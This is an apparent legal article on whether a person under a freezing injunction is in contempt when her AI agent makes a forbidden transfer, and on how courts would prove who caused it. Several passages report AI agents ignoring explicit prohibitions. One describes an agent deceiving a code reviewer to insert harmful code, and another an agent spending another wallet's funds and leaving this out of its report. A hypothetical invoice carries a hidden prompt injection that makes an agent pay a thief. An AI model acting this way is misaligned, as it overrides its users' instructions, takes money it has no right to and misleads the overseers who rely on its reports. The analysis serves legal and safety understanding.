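### The concrete companies whose employees disobeyed

*Re Supply of Ready Mixed Concrete (No 2)* concerned companies under injunctions connected with the Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1976, a competition statute. The Independent reported that the companies had instructed their employees not to make any arrangement contrary to the Act. In 1983 some employees ignored the instruction, met representatives of two other companies also under injunctions, and agreed how to share out future work. The Director General of Fair Trading asked the court to seize the companies' assets for contempt.

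The Court of Appeal sided with the employers twice. According to the Law Gazette, Lord Donaldson held in 1991 that one company was not liable because it had expressly forbidden the conduct, had a reasonable system for monitoring its employee, and had not given him even apparent authority to make the agreement. In 1993 Lord Justice Russell held that an express prohibition was enough without monitoring if the employee also lacked apparent authority.

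The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected both decisions in November 1994, in a judgment also known as *Director General of Fair Trading v Pioneer Concrete (UK) Ltd*. According to the summary in The Times' *Companies liable through employees* (1994), the central reasoning was that a company can carry on business only through employees acting on its behalf, so what they do in the course of their employment is the company's business. If they act contrary to a court order, the company can be in contempt.

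The Law Gazette explains that the Lords required consent to the breach only from the employees who made the market-sharing agreement work, not from the companies' senior managers. A company's ban on such agreements, and how well it enforced that ban, did not affect whether it was in contempt, but could reduce the penalty. Lord Templeman nevertheless suggested that the fines in the case were "derisory".

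### Does the concrete case apply to software?

Suppose Ms R trades through a company, and the freezing injunction is against the company. The finance director types an instruction to the AI agent not to pay anyone abroad, but it sends the £200,000 anyway. If an employee had ignored that instruction, the company could not rely on it as a defence. It would be strange if the company could escape contempt by using software instead, especially as a company can usually set a payment limit more easily than it can stop its salesmen from meeting in secret.

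The company's best reply is that the employees in the concrete case knew what they were doing, so the Lords could find a deliberate act and a guilty state of mind in particular people and attribute the act to their employer. When an AI agent disregards an instruction, it may be that nobody at the company chose the payment, and software cannot give consent that a court could attribute to anyone.

*Stancomb* weakens that reply. Warrington thought that a council would be liable for a forbidden act even if its employee had done it "through carelessness, neglect or even in dereliction of his duty". An applicant could therefore point to the employee who gave the AI agent access to the account without a working limit. A court would have to extend the reasoning slightly, because the careless employee in *Stancomb* would have done the forbidden act himself, whereas this employee only made it possible.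 It would probably do so for a company, because otherwise a company would be liable for less as it automated more of its work.

The principle seems to apply beyond competition law. The Lords relied heavily on the need to deter agreements that Parliament regards as harmful. But in a dispute about freezing orders, where that policy is irrelevant, Rose relied on the same judgment's treatment of intention.

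### Individuals and the duty to take reasonable steps

Ms R is an individual, and the Law Gazette describes the *Stancomb* line of cases as confined to injunctions against corporations. A more forgiving test, from *Hone v Page* (1980), applies to individuals who employ other people. Slade (2013) sets it out in *Back Office Ltd v Percival & Ors*. The respondent is in breach through other people's acts only if those people were the respondent's employees or legal agents and were acting in the course of that work. The respondent must also have authorised the acts, or could have foreseen the possibility of them and failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent them.

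*Back Office* gives some idea of what reasonable steps are. A new payroll company, Liquidity, and several people connected with it promised the court not to approach 279 clients of a competitor until 5 March 2013. Such a promise is called an undertaking, and breaking it is contempt, just as breaking an order is. The day after giving it, Liquidity's two directors called a staff meeting, handed out the list of clients and told everyone to stay away from them. They did not monitor the sales staff, who worked on commission. In February 2013, a salesman telephoned two clients on the list and asked for their business.

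Slade applied the *Tuvalu* rule on directors' responsibility and held that the claimant had not proved that the directors had failed to take reasonable steps. There appeared to have been no breaches for seven months, and the directors trusted their salesmen, although the commission gave those men a reason to break the rules. Another salesman, James Percival, had given the undertaking personally and was in contempt for an email he wrote himself, even though he insisted that he had never intended to breach the undertaking.

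*Hone v Page* does not apply directly to Ms R, because her AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal agent. Treating the software as her tool could therefore leave her worse off than if she had hired a bookkeeper. If a bookkeeper made an unauthorised payment, the applicant would have to show that Ms R could have foreseen it and had not done enough to prevent it. If the AI agent made the same payment, the applicant might argue that it was Ms R's own act and that her precautions were irrelevant.

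A court should avoid that difference if it can, and one way is to rely on the requirement that the respondent know what she is doing. If Ms R could not reasonably have foreseen the payment, or took every reasonable step to prevent it, she did not knowingly make it in any useful sense. If she foresaw such a payment and left the agent able to make it, the applicant has a much better argument that she did. *Hone v Page* is therefore a sensible guide to an individual's responsibility for software, but no English authority requires a judge to use it in this way.

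### American cases in which creditors blamed a computer

American bankruptcy courts have repeatedly dealt with creditors who blame an automated system for breaking a legal prohibition. When someone files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay forbids creditors to continue collecting their debts. If the court later releases the debtor from those debts, a discharge injunction forbids creditors from ever collecting them. Many creditors send bills by computer, and the bills may keep going out after the creditor is legally required to stop.

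An early example is *McCormack v. Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corp*, decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Hampshire in 1996. According to a one-line summary in Midpage's *Butz v People First Federal*, its principle is that sophisticated enterprises must adjust their procedures to comply with the bankruptcy stay. In 2003, the appellate panel that hears bankruptcy appeals in the western United States held that a computer error could establish a "willful" violation, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *The Bankruptcy Hotline* (2003).

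The test for a "willful" violation is close to the English test for contempt. Weil's *Computers Are People Too* explains that the creditor must have known of the stay and intended the actions that violated it, but need not have intended a violation. In one case it discusses, the Small Business Administration, an American government agency, had tried to stop collecting from a company, Wedco, and to pursue its guarantors instead. The agency's computer system sent Wedco a collection notice anyway. The agency argued that the notice was inadvertent and therefore not willful, but the court rejected this defence.

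Ward and Smith's *Can actions be inadvertent and intentional simultaneously?* describes a medical practice that unsuccessfully blamed its billing software for an invoice it sent to a patient a month into his bankruptcy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina cited that case when it rejected a landlord's similar argument, and said the majority view is that a violation can be willful even if it follows a clerical or computer error. In *Ennis*, a bank investigated as soon as the debtor complained, fixed the fault in its computer and offered to pay his losses, but its good-faith mistake was still no defence, according to Ward and Smith's *A Blueprint for Damage Control for Bankruptcy Code Violations*.

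The closest comparison with an AI agent may be a case in Financial Services Perspectives' *Bradley's Bankruptcy Basics* (2022). A creditor had an order to deduct money from a debtor's wages. When the debtor went bankrupt, the creditor closed its own file but did not end the order. Deductions began when the debtor's disposable income later rose above a certain limit, without anyone at the creditor deciding to make them. After learning of the problem, the creditor took 19 days to end the order, and the debtor lost money from at least two more pay packets. By failing to end the order, the creditor breached both the automatic stay and the discharge injunction.

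In these decisions, the courts describe the respondent's conduct broadly. It is enough that the creditor knew of the prohibition and ran the collection system that broke it, even if no employee knew that the computer was about to send a particular letter. An English applicant could ask a judge to look at Ms R's AI agent in the same way.

But American courts are not unanimous. In *In re Hamrick* (1994), a court treated a government accounting office's demand for payment as an innocent clerical error rather than a willful violation. The usual remedy for violating a stay is also compensation for the debtor, whereas an English committal application can lead to prison. The creditors were mostly institutions that could have changed their systems, and their programs followed fixed rules. Ms R may have had no way to know in advance that her AI agent would choose the £200,000 payment. The American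 cases are therefore more persuasive against a bank or a trading company than against her.

### The Law Commission's three defences

Parliament could settle some of these doubts by adopting the Law Commission's recommendations on contempt. The Commission's *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (November 2025) proposes a separate form of contempt for breaching an order. The respondent would be liable without proof of any intention to interfere with justice because, the Commission reasons, a respondent who has been given an order already knows what it requires. The order would need a contempt warning on its face, according to the Law Gazette. The penal notice on a freezing injunction would presumably be enough.

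A respondent would have three defences, and would have to prove any of them on the balance of probabilities:

- The conduct that constituted the breach was accidental.
- The respondent did not realise that she was breaching the order because she had made an innocent mistake of fact.
- The respondent did not know of the order. This defence applies only if the court announced the order orally when she was not there, or if the order binds the whole world.

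Ms R could not use the last defence, because the applicant's lawyers served a written order on her. She could use the defence of mistake if, for example, she set a payment limit of £100,000 and the bank's website wrongly showed the limit as active. The defence would not cover a belief that a freezing injunction did not apply to payments by software, because the Commission expressly excludes mistakes about the terms of the order. On this point the proposal matches Rose's decision about Mr Varma.

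The defence of accident is harder to apply to an AI agent because it depends on which conduct is relevant. Ms R can say that the £200,000 payment was accidental because she neither chose nor expected it, but running an AI agent with access to her account was not accidental. The Commission's summary does not define "accidental", so the proposal, like the present law, leaves open which conduct should be assessed.

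The burden of proof could matter more to Ms R than the definitions. At present, as *Integral* shows, she only has to produce some evidence for a defence, and the judge must then give her the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Under the Law Commission's proposal, she would lose if the judge could not decide from the evidence whether the payment was an accident. It may often be hard to discover why an AI agent made a payment, so judges could be left undecided more often than in a case about a letter nobody posted. But the Commission says its recommendations largely retain and codify what an applicant must currently prove. The present rules apply until Parliament changes the law.

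### Ms R orders the transfer

The strength of Ms R's plea depends on what she asked the AI agent to do. In each version below, she has read the order before she gives any instruction, so it does not matter that the software was running when the lawyers served her. Each version involves the same £200,000 transfer, and no exception covers it.

In the simplest case, Ms R tells the AI agent to send £200,000 to an account in Dubai that evening, and it does. She knew of the order and decided to make the payment. The agent's ability to plan its own steps is irrelevant, because it planned only how to carry out her decision. She would be in contempt even if she believed that the order covered only cash or allowed payments to relatives.

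Ms R has an arguable defence only if she was wrong about a fact. Suppose the AI agent had told her that morning that her assets were worth £1,400,000, because it had counted some coins twice. On that figure, she could have spent £200,000 and stayed above £1,000,000. The *Masri* test requires her to have known the facts that made the payment a breach, and she did not know that her surplus was only £150,000. The applicant would reply that she must keep track of her own assets, and that she had recently sworn an affidavit giving a much lower total. That argument would be strong if she had noticed the difference and chosen the convenient figure. If she honestly relied on an agent whose earlier reports had always been accurate, a judge should hesitate to find contempt.

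Ms R might instead order a payment of £100,000, which she is entitled to make, and the AI agent might send £200,000. She would not have ordered the payment that broke the injunction, so her case would be much closer to one in which the AI agent pays against her instructions.

### Ms R sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means

Now suppose Ms R writes: "Keep my money away from my creditors." She does not mention any payment. The AI agent works out that a company abroad would be hard for the claimant to reach, and sends it £200,000.

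The applicant's case is strong. Ms R asked for the result that the injunction exists to prevent, and she gave the instruction to software that she knew could move her money. In terms of *Hone v Page*, she authorised what happened. A respondent who authorises a forbidden act is not excused because she left the details to somebody else, so it should not matter that Ms R did not know whether the money would go to Dubai or Panama. The instruction may also help to prove that she meant to interfere with the administration of justice.

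Ms R's best argument is that her instruction did not require a breach. A person can lawfully protect money from creditors by negotiating with them, contesting a weak claim or asking the court to vary the order. She might add that she expected the AI agent to stay within the law, just as a client who tells a solicitor to do everything possible to save the business expects the solicitor to do so lawfully. The comparison would help her if she had told the AI agent about the injunction and asked it to find lawful options. Without such a limit, a judge would probably be sure that she knew the kind of thing that would happen.

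The case is closer if the goal is innocent. Suppose Ms R asks the AI agent to earn the best return it can on her spare cash, and it puts £200,000 into a fund abroad. She did not want to defeat the claim, and the agent could have followed her instruction by investing £100,000. But her motive does not affect whether she is in contempt, and a £200,000 investment was an obvious possibility once she had given the agent access to the whole account. She knew she was free to use less than £150,000 and did not tell the agent. Under *Hone v Page*, that looks like a foreseeable breach that she took no step to prevent.

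Ms R can answer that *Hone v Page* concerns employers and that a failure to think about a spending limit is carelessness. The applicant probably has the stronger argument, because the AI agent was doing the job that Ms R gave it after she had read the order. But a judge who required proof that she knew of the particular payment would decide in her favour, and no authority on software prevents that.

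### The AI agent pays despite a clear prohibition

Ms R is in her strongest position so far if she instructed the AI agent never to make a payment that would leave her with less than £1,000,000, and it made one anyway. As an individual, she can argue that she did what the order required and that the payment was "accidental and unintentional" in Lord Wilberforce's sense. If the order were against a company, the concrete case would suggest that the instruction could reduce the penalty but not prevent a finding of contempt.

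The applicant's best answer is that someone who chooses to rely on an unpredictable system cannot treat its unexpected actions as accidents, even if she did not want them. Ms R knew, or could easily have found out, that AI agents do not always follow instructions. She could have paid her bills by hand or asked the bank to impose a limit. Instead she kept using the software for its convenience, and the applicant bore the risk that it would empty the account. The Small Business Administration had also tried to stop its collection, but the American court still held it responsible for the notice.

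Ms R would reply that this punishes carelessness as if it were disobedience. The law usually makes a careless person pay for the damage and reserves prison for something worse. She tried to obey the judge but chose an ineffective method. The applicant's argument also has no obvious limit. Employees, banks and ordinary software also make mistakes, so almost any respondent who runs a business could lose the excuse of accident as soon as she relied on someone or something else. The Law Commission decided that recklessness should not be enough for general contempt, which covers interference with justice outside the specific categories of contempt. This gives Ms R some support, although the Commission deliberately set a lower threshold for breaching an order.

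Neither argument works for every case, because "unpredictable" covers a wide range of risks. It would be excessive to imprison Ms R for a failure nobody had reason to expect, but too generous to excuse her if the software had ignored the same instruction the week before. The *Hone v Page* test distinguishes these cases by what she could have foreseen and what she did about it.

Suppose Ms R had typed the prohibition, tested it, and capped the AI agent's total spending from her account at £100,000. The bank's system fails, and the £200,000 goes through. She has taken at least as much care as the directors in *Back Office*, who held one meeting and handed out a list. An applicant would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had failed to take a reasonable step.

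If Ms R had only typed the prohibition, the result is less certain. *Back Office* helps her, because much of what the directors did was tell people what not to do. But the directors had reason to trust employees who understood the instruction and could lose their jobs for ignoring it, a threat that does not deter software. The applicant could cite Gong's advice to put firm limits in or near the wallet as evidence of what a reasonable user does. If Ms R could have set such a limit in five minutes, a judge might well hold that the typed instruction was not enough. If her bank offered no such control and the software had obeyed the instruction for months, she should probably have the benefit of the doubt.

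An earlier warning could remove that doubt. Suppose that on Wednesday the AI agent ignores an instruction to make no payments and sends a supplier £60,000. The payment is within Ms R's surplus, so it does not break the injunction. She sees it, repeats the instruction in capital letters and leaves the software connected to the account. On Friday the agent sends £200,000 abroad. She can no longer say that she had no reason to expect it to disobey, and repeating an instruction it had already ignored is hardly a reasonable precaution.

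### An outsider hijacks the AI agent

In the last version, a thief sends Ms R an invoice in which he has hidden an instruction to any AI agent to transfer money to him. Her AI agent reads the invoice and sends him £200,000.

Ms R has a convincing answer, because this is a theft and not her own dealing, and the order does not require her to guarantee her assets' safety. Even if a court applied the *Hone v Page* test to software, the thief was not doing her work. Under the Law Commission's proposal, this would also be one of the clearest examples of accidental conduct, if she could prove the hijacking.

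The applicant can argue that hidden instructions are a known danger, and that Ms R created the opportunity for the theft by letting the same software read strangers' documents and control frozen money. That may show that she was careless, but it does not make the theft a payment by her. The American computer cases do not help the applicant, because the creditors' systems in those cases were collecting the creditors' own debts.

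Ms R would lose this protection if she had arranged the attack or invited someone to carry it out, because the outsider would be acting with her encouragement under paragraph 5(3). Her position would also change if she discovered the first theft and left the AI agent connected while a second invoice arrived. The second payment would still benefit the thief, not her, but the applicant could ask the court to infer that she was content for the money to disappear.

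An AI agent can also be manipulated without being hijacked. A seller might hide text on a website that makes AI agents overestimate the value of his tokens, so that Ms R's AI agent buys £200,000 of them for her. She has been misled, but the AI agent was still choosing investments on her behalf, and she now owns what it bought. A human fund manager can be deceived in the same way and still be acting for the client. The applicant would have a reasonable case that the purchase was Ms R's own dealing, and her defence would again depend on whether she had foreseen a purchase of that size and what she had done to prevent it.

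## How would it be proved who caused the transfer?

Ms R's defence depends on what she told the AI agent. Suppose she says the agent sent the £200,000 abroad without any prompting, and the applicant says she told it to. Nobody else saw what she typed, and the software cannot testify. To meet the criminal standard of proof, the applicant will usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as where the money went, what Ms R did beforehand and what the surviving records contain.

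### How a court infers an instruction

In *Barclays Bank v Dylan*, a High Court judgment of 31 July 2024, Rajah (2024) set out the rules for proving contempt by inference, drawn largely from *Masri*. A judge may infer an essential fact only if the inference is so compelling that no reasonable person would fail to draw it. If the evidence is entirely circumstantial, the facts must rule out every conclusion except that the respondent committed the contempt. The judge must be sure of any fact that is a necessary step towards the conclusion, but need not be sure of every piece of evidence.

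Suppose the money went to a company owned by Ms R's cousin. The applicant shows that Ms R raised the AI agent's spending limit the night before the transfer, and that she probably opened its app that morning. The judge could doubt that she opened the app and still be sure that she told the agent to make the transfer at some time. But if she could only have told it that morning, through the app, the judge would have to be sure that she opened it.

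The application fails if the evidence leaves a reasonable possibility that the AI agent acted alone, provided that Ms R would be innocent in that case.

### The companies that moved to the British Virgin Islands

The Barclays case shows how a judge decides when everyone blames somebody else. Scott Dylan, David Antrobus and Jack Mason ran a group of about 60 companies. In November 2021 Barclays sued them and others, alleging that they had conspired to exploit its automated decision-making and borrow without authority. The bank obtained freezing orders for up to £13,734,716.57, including orders against two of the companies and Mr Mason. On 23 March 2022, two companies in the British Virgin Islands took over the group.

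It was hard to tell who had arranged this. The filings at Companies House, the public register of companies, did not identify the person who made them. The signatures on related loan documents had been blacked out, and someone answered the bank's questions from an anonymous "legal" email address. In October 2023, all three men swore that the transfers were the work of Rea Barreau, a professional director in the Seychelles.

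Their accounts diverged at the trial. On the fifth day, Mr Dylan admitted contempt over two sets of transfers, but said he had only given advice and that unnamed "others" had carried out the steps. Mr Antrobus still relied on Ms Barreau and denied any prior knowledge. Mr Mason said he had learned of the transfers the day after they happened.

Rajah disbelieved both denials. He was sure that, contrary to the men's claim, Ms Barreau had not become a director in February 2022. The first filing about her gave a date in April, and only a later one gave the February date. In the weeks after her supposed appointment, three separate legal teams had told the court that Mr Antrobus was the sole director. Mr Antrobus admitted never having had any contact with her. The judge found it "inherently incredible" that she had valued the group, found a buyer and sold it without contacting him.

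Other evidence suggested a shared plan. Mr Dylan had asked for an overnight valuation a few days earlier, and the other two men had resigned as directors the day before the transfers. Bank documents linked all three to the offshore companies, and the same people kept running the business. The judge concluded that Mr Antrobus and Mr Mason had knowingly assisted or permitted the breaches.

One charge concerned Mr Mason's own shares. Nobody produced a signed transfer or the company's share register, and the judge could not be sure that anyone had completed the formalities. But he was sure that Mr Mason and Mr Antrobus knew about and permitted filings showing the shares as transferred, and he held that this was a dealing with the shares. An applicant may therefore succeed without reconstructing every step of a transaction. The finding also gives some help to an applicant who says that Ms R knowingly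 let a dealing happen, although Mr Mason, as a director, could have corrected the filings.

### Which of those inferences carry over to an AI agent

The destination of the money is at least as informative when software sends it as when a person does. An AI agent looking for a good return has no obvious reason to choose a dormant company owned by Ms R's cousin. If the money ends up where Ms R can still use it, the applicant has evidence of both motive and control.

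Preparations are also evidence when an AI agent moves the money, because a person usually has to make them. The equivalent of the directors' resignations might be Ms R removing the approval step on Thursday, a day before the transfer. Adding the cousin's company to the list of permitted payees would be even more damaging. She might have an innocent reason for one of these changes, but a judge would find it harder to believe that several were a coincidence.

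Changing her explanation would hurt Ms R's case as much as it hurt the three men's. Mr Mason gave one account of his shares in an affidavit and another under cross-examination, when he admitted that nobody had moved them on the date he had sworn to. If Ms R first tells the applicant that the payment was an ordinary investment, and blames the AI agent only a year later, the judge may conclude that she invented the second explanation.

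The reasoning about Ms Barreau's independence is much less useful to an applicant. It was not credible that a human director would sell a large business without speaking to the man she was replacing, but an AI agent can choose a counterparty and pay it within minutes without meeting or messaging anyone. Although silence between Mr Antrobus and Ms Barreau discredited his account, a complete log with no message from Ms R before the transfer would support hers.

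### The records an AI agent leaves

Rajah noted a "dearth" of documents from the time of the transfers. An AI agent may leave a much fuller record, depending on how its developer and host designed it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that structured information such as the user's prompts can help establish the cause of an incident, but that existing reporting processes are not good enough for incidents involving AI agents.

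| Record | What it can show | Main weakness | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | What Ms R asked for, and when | She may have used another account or device | Ms R, host or developer |
| Permission settings | Limits, permitted payees and changes to them | A payment within the limit may still be one she did not want | Host, bank or wallet provider |
| Tool calls (commands to other software) | What the AI agent read and did, in order | They do not explain why | Host or developer |
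| Approvals | Whether someone accepted the payment | They may identify an account and not a person | Host, bank or wallet provider |
| Payment records | Amount, time, recipient and credential | Ms R and the software may use the same login | Bank, wallet provider or public blockchain |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | It may not give the real cause | Host or developer, if either keeps it |

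How much the instructions prove depends on what kind of AI agent Ms R used. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, distinguishes agents that follow a specific command from agents that pursue a goal over many steps. If Ms R typed a command to exchange one named asset for another, the log is almost enough to prove who chose the transaction. If she typed "earn the best return", the log proves only what goal she set, and the applicant needs the tool calls to show how the AI agent got from that goal to the payment.

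Payment records alone may be weak evidence of who was responsible. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports a senior bank official's admission that banks have difficulty telling whether activity comes from an AI agent that the customer authorised or from one that has gone astray. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, American law presumes that an electronic transfer was authorised if the consumer handed over credentials so that an AI agent could pay, even if the agent did more than the consumer intended. That rule decides whether the customer or the bank bears a loss, but it would not prove to an English judge that Ms R ordered a payment.

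Better records are technically possible. Mondaq reports that the card network Visa requires companies offering payments by AI agents to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep transaction records. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a wallet that pays only if the AI agent attaches a mandate signed with the user's key. In the paper's example, the user lets the AI agent buy up to three units of a product at $100 each from one seller before a set date. The wallet checks the payment against those terms and records a permanent link between the payment and the mandate.

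A signed mandate to pay £200,000 to the cousin's company would be close to an admission by Ms R that she caused the transfer. A mandate to "invest up to £250,000" would prove much less, because she might have authorised investments up to that amount without expecting that payment. Acharya accepts that an AI agent could still act undesirably within its permitted scope, and he assessed the design by argument rather than by testing it on real payments. Algithami proposes a similar "policy decision record" of the rules that software checked before a transfer. Until such records are common, the applicant may have to piece together the sequence of events from several companies' logs.

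### Why the model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is not a reliable account of what caused a payment. Ms R's AI agent might have written, "Overseas funds offer a better yield, so I will transfer £200,000." She would present this as proof that the software made an investment decision by itself. If the agent had written that she wanted to keep the money from her creditors, the applicant would present that as proof that she had instructed the transfer.

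Researchers have tested whether models describe their reasoning accurately by slipping a hint about the answer into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that models often invent a derivation for the answer the hint supplied. Models built to reason step by step do better than others but are still far from perfect.

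*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without relying on planted hints, which are artificial and which an advocate might say differ from ordinary use. It changed parts of a request and observed whether the model's behaviour changed. In some cases, the written reasoning omitted important parts of the decision. In one, the model's prior knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning gave no indication of this. Such omissions make it harder to prove from the reasoning alone that an AI agent did, or did not, act on an instruction.

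A judge cannot tell whether an agent's written reasoning led to its decision just by reading it carefully. According to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model used the steps to reach its answer or produced them afterwards as a justification. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change a step and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model depends on that step. If the answer stays the same, the model reached it some other way.

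An expert in Ms R's case could run a similar test, giving the AI agent her alleged instruction in many runs and leaving it out in many others. If the agent sent money to the cousin's company in most of the runs with the instruction and none of the runs without it, the instruction would look like the cause. If it did so equally often in both, the result would count against the applicant's theory. But the developer may have replaced the model, and the expert would have to recreate the emails and prices that the agent read that day. Algithami also notes that these models can give different outputs for the same input. The experiment would therefore show what the software tends to do, and the judge would still have to decide what happened on that Friday.

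The text still has some value because, if the reasoning contains the cousin's account number, the AI agent must have obtained it from somewhere, and the tool calls may show where. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also depends on the model and the task, so an expert might defend one system's reasoning more confidently than another's. But a fluent explanation may persuade a judge more than it should. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this misplaced trust, and gives the example of a model whose plausible legal reasoning masks a bias from its training data.

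### Getting the records, and the right to silence

Ms R may hold her own copy of the conversation, but the most useful logs will often belong to a company. In the Barclays case, the bank obtained orders in January 2024 requiring Citibank to disclose documents about an American company that had become the group's main lender. Charts in Citibank's files showed the three men as its equal owners and directors, although Mr Antrobus and Mr Mason had denied any connection with it. The administrator of one of the frozen companies supplied the emails about the overnight valuation. An applicant in Ms R's case could ask for similar orders against the bank, the host and the developer, if the court has jurisdiction over them. The applicant could also ask for an order to preserve logs before they are routinely deleted.

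Missing records do not always count against the respondent. The three men said that emails had disappeared because the administrator had not paid for a software subscription. The judge did draw an adverse inference about a £350,000 loan, but Mr Mason could have obtained the relevant company's documents and had produced none. Ms R's position should likewise depend on whether she could have kept or produced the records. If she deleted the conversation the day after she received the application, a judge may infer that it would have harmed her. A judge can infer nothing about her from a missing log if the host deletes every log after 30 days and she had no way to save it.

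The privilege against self-incrimination lets a person refuse to give answers or documents that would tend to expose them to a criminal charge or a penalty. The model order allows for this privilege by treating only a *wrongful* refusal to disclose assets as contempt. Someone accused of contempt also has a right to silence, so the applicant cannot force Ms R to explain what she told the AI agent. But she cannot use her privilege to stop a bank or host from disclosing its own records. English courts have been more willing to protect answers that a person is compelled to give than documents that already exist. Messages she typed before the dispute are therefore less likely to be protected, but a judge might still refuse to make her hand them over for use in an attempt to imprison her.

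Ms R's silence may count against her. Rajah adopted a passage from *Masri*, based on a concession by counsel, that a court may draw adverse inferences in contempt proceedings as far as it could in a comparable criminal case. If the payment went to Ms R's cousin and she doesn't explain it, the judge may take that into account, because she could be expected to know the reason. It would be much less fair to hold her silence against her if the question were why the model chose one investment fund over another, since she may have no idea.

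### How plausible is an unprompted transfer?

AI agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for, which matters to a judge who has to exclude innocent explanations. It is harder to establish how often this happens, and the best-documented case does not measure payments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. Each AI agent had to get through a simulated network to solve a challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the person who reviewed it, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

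Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, and for Mythos 5 alone the figure is nine out of 43, or about 21 per cent. A court could not apply either percentage to Ms R, because a cyber test does not measure how often an AI agent that pays invoices makes a payment its user did not want. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were not fully independent, because some AI agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

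There is less evidence about incidents involving money. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an incident on 26 June 2026, when an OpenAI research model was updating a prototype for cryptocurrency trading. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to use one that it found, but it searched 362 addresses and paid for the work from somebody else's wallet. The tokens came from a test network and had no market value. The model's written reasoning, quoted in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, raised the question of ethics and then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". The model's final report omitted the source of the funds.

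That omission matters to anyone relying on an AI agent's own summary. Here the written reasoning revealed more than the report, so a court should want both, even though the reasoning has weaknesses. OpenAI did not discover the incident until 25 September, and a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost them by then. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that an earlier set of disclosures did not indicate how often its models misbehave.

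An AI agent has mistakenly sent far too much real money. According to CoinTurk's *Lobstar Wilde kripto cüzdanında yapay zekâ hatası* (2026), an agent that managed a cryptocurrency wallet received a request for a donation in February 2026. It should have sent a few tokens, but it transferred its whole holding of 52.4 million, worth about $441,000, to a stranger. According to early explanations, the agent had misread a figure, and no human had to approve the transfer. If Ms R says that she authorised £20,000 and the AI agent sent £200,000, this incident makes her account easier to believe.

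Larger collections of incidents do not show how often such incidents happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of them happened in real use, but it chose incidents that someone had described in enough detail and did not count the tasks AI agents completed without trouble.

Reports from American banks in October 2026 come closer to Ms R's situation. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports, citing Axios, that AI agents in customers' accounts were largely following their users' instructions, although some had apparently acted without approval, for example by calling a bank to make a complaint. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to IBTimes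 UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major AI agents to gain access in the "tens and twenties" each week, but that figure does not measure payments that customers did not want.

These incidents make it hard for an applicant to dismiss "the software did it" as fanciful, but they help Ms R more with some payments than with others. In the AISI and OpenAI cases, the AI agent overstepped its limits to finish its task, and in the donation case it got an amount wrong. An oversized investment or a payment to a stranger fits those patterns. None of the incidents involved an AI agent that, without any suggestion from its user, hid the user's money from a creditor in a place where the user could get it back.

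If the £200,000 went to the cousin's company, Ms R would therefore need a more specific explanation. She might say that the AI agent had access to her inbox, read the freezing injunction there, found the company's bank details in an old email and inferred that she would want the money kept safe. Software that pursues goals and reads documents could conceivably do this, and the tool calls could test her account. If they show that the AI agent opened both emails shortly before the payment, and a complete log contains no instruction from Ms R, a judge could hardly be sure that she ordered it. If they show that the AI agent never opened either email, and that someone using her login entered the company's details the night before, her explanation fails.

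## When is a developer or host with notice in contempt?

The companies that hold an AI agent's records may also be able to stop its payments. Suppose that on Wednesday, the day after Ms R's AI agent sent £200,000 abroad, the applicant's lawyers email the freezing injunction to every company that helps to run the agent. On Friday the agent sends another £50,000. Under paragraph 17 of the model order, anyone notified of the order is in contempt if they "knowingly" assist in or permit a breach.

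No reported decision appears to apply that paragraph to an AI company, but English courts have applied the same principle to banks for more than forty years. Those cases suggest that carelessness alone does not put a company in contempt. A company takes a serious risk of contempt if it knows which AI agent is Ms R's, knows that the agent will probably pay away frozen money, and leaves the agent running when it could stop it. We assume for now that all the companies are in England, because foreign companies raise further problems.

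### What a third party must know

The injunction orders Ms R not to dispose of her assets. It does not order her software supplier to do anything, but third parties must still respect it because nobody may deliberately obstruct a court.

The Court of Appeal explained the difference in *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL* (1982), where banks that had received freezing orders wanted to know what such orders required of them. Lord Justice Eveleigh, as quoted by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, said that a respondent is in contempt if he breaches the order after having notice of it. A third party is in contempt only if, knowing the terms of the injunction, "he wilfully assists" the respondent to disobey it. This applies whether or not the respondent has had notice. An applicant can therefore warn the companies before serving Ms R, so that she has no chance to empty the accounts first.

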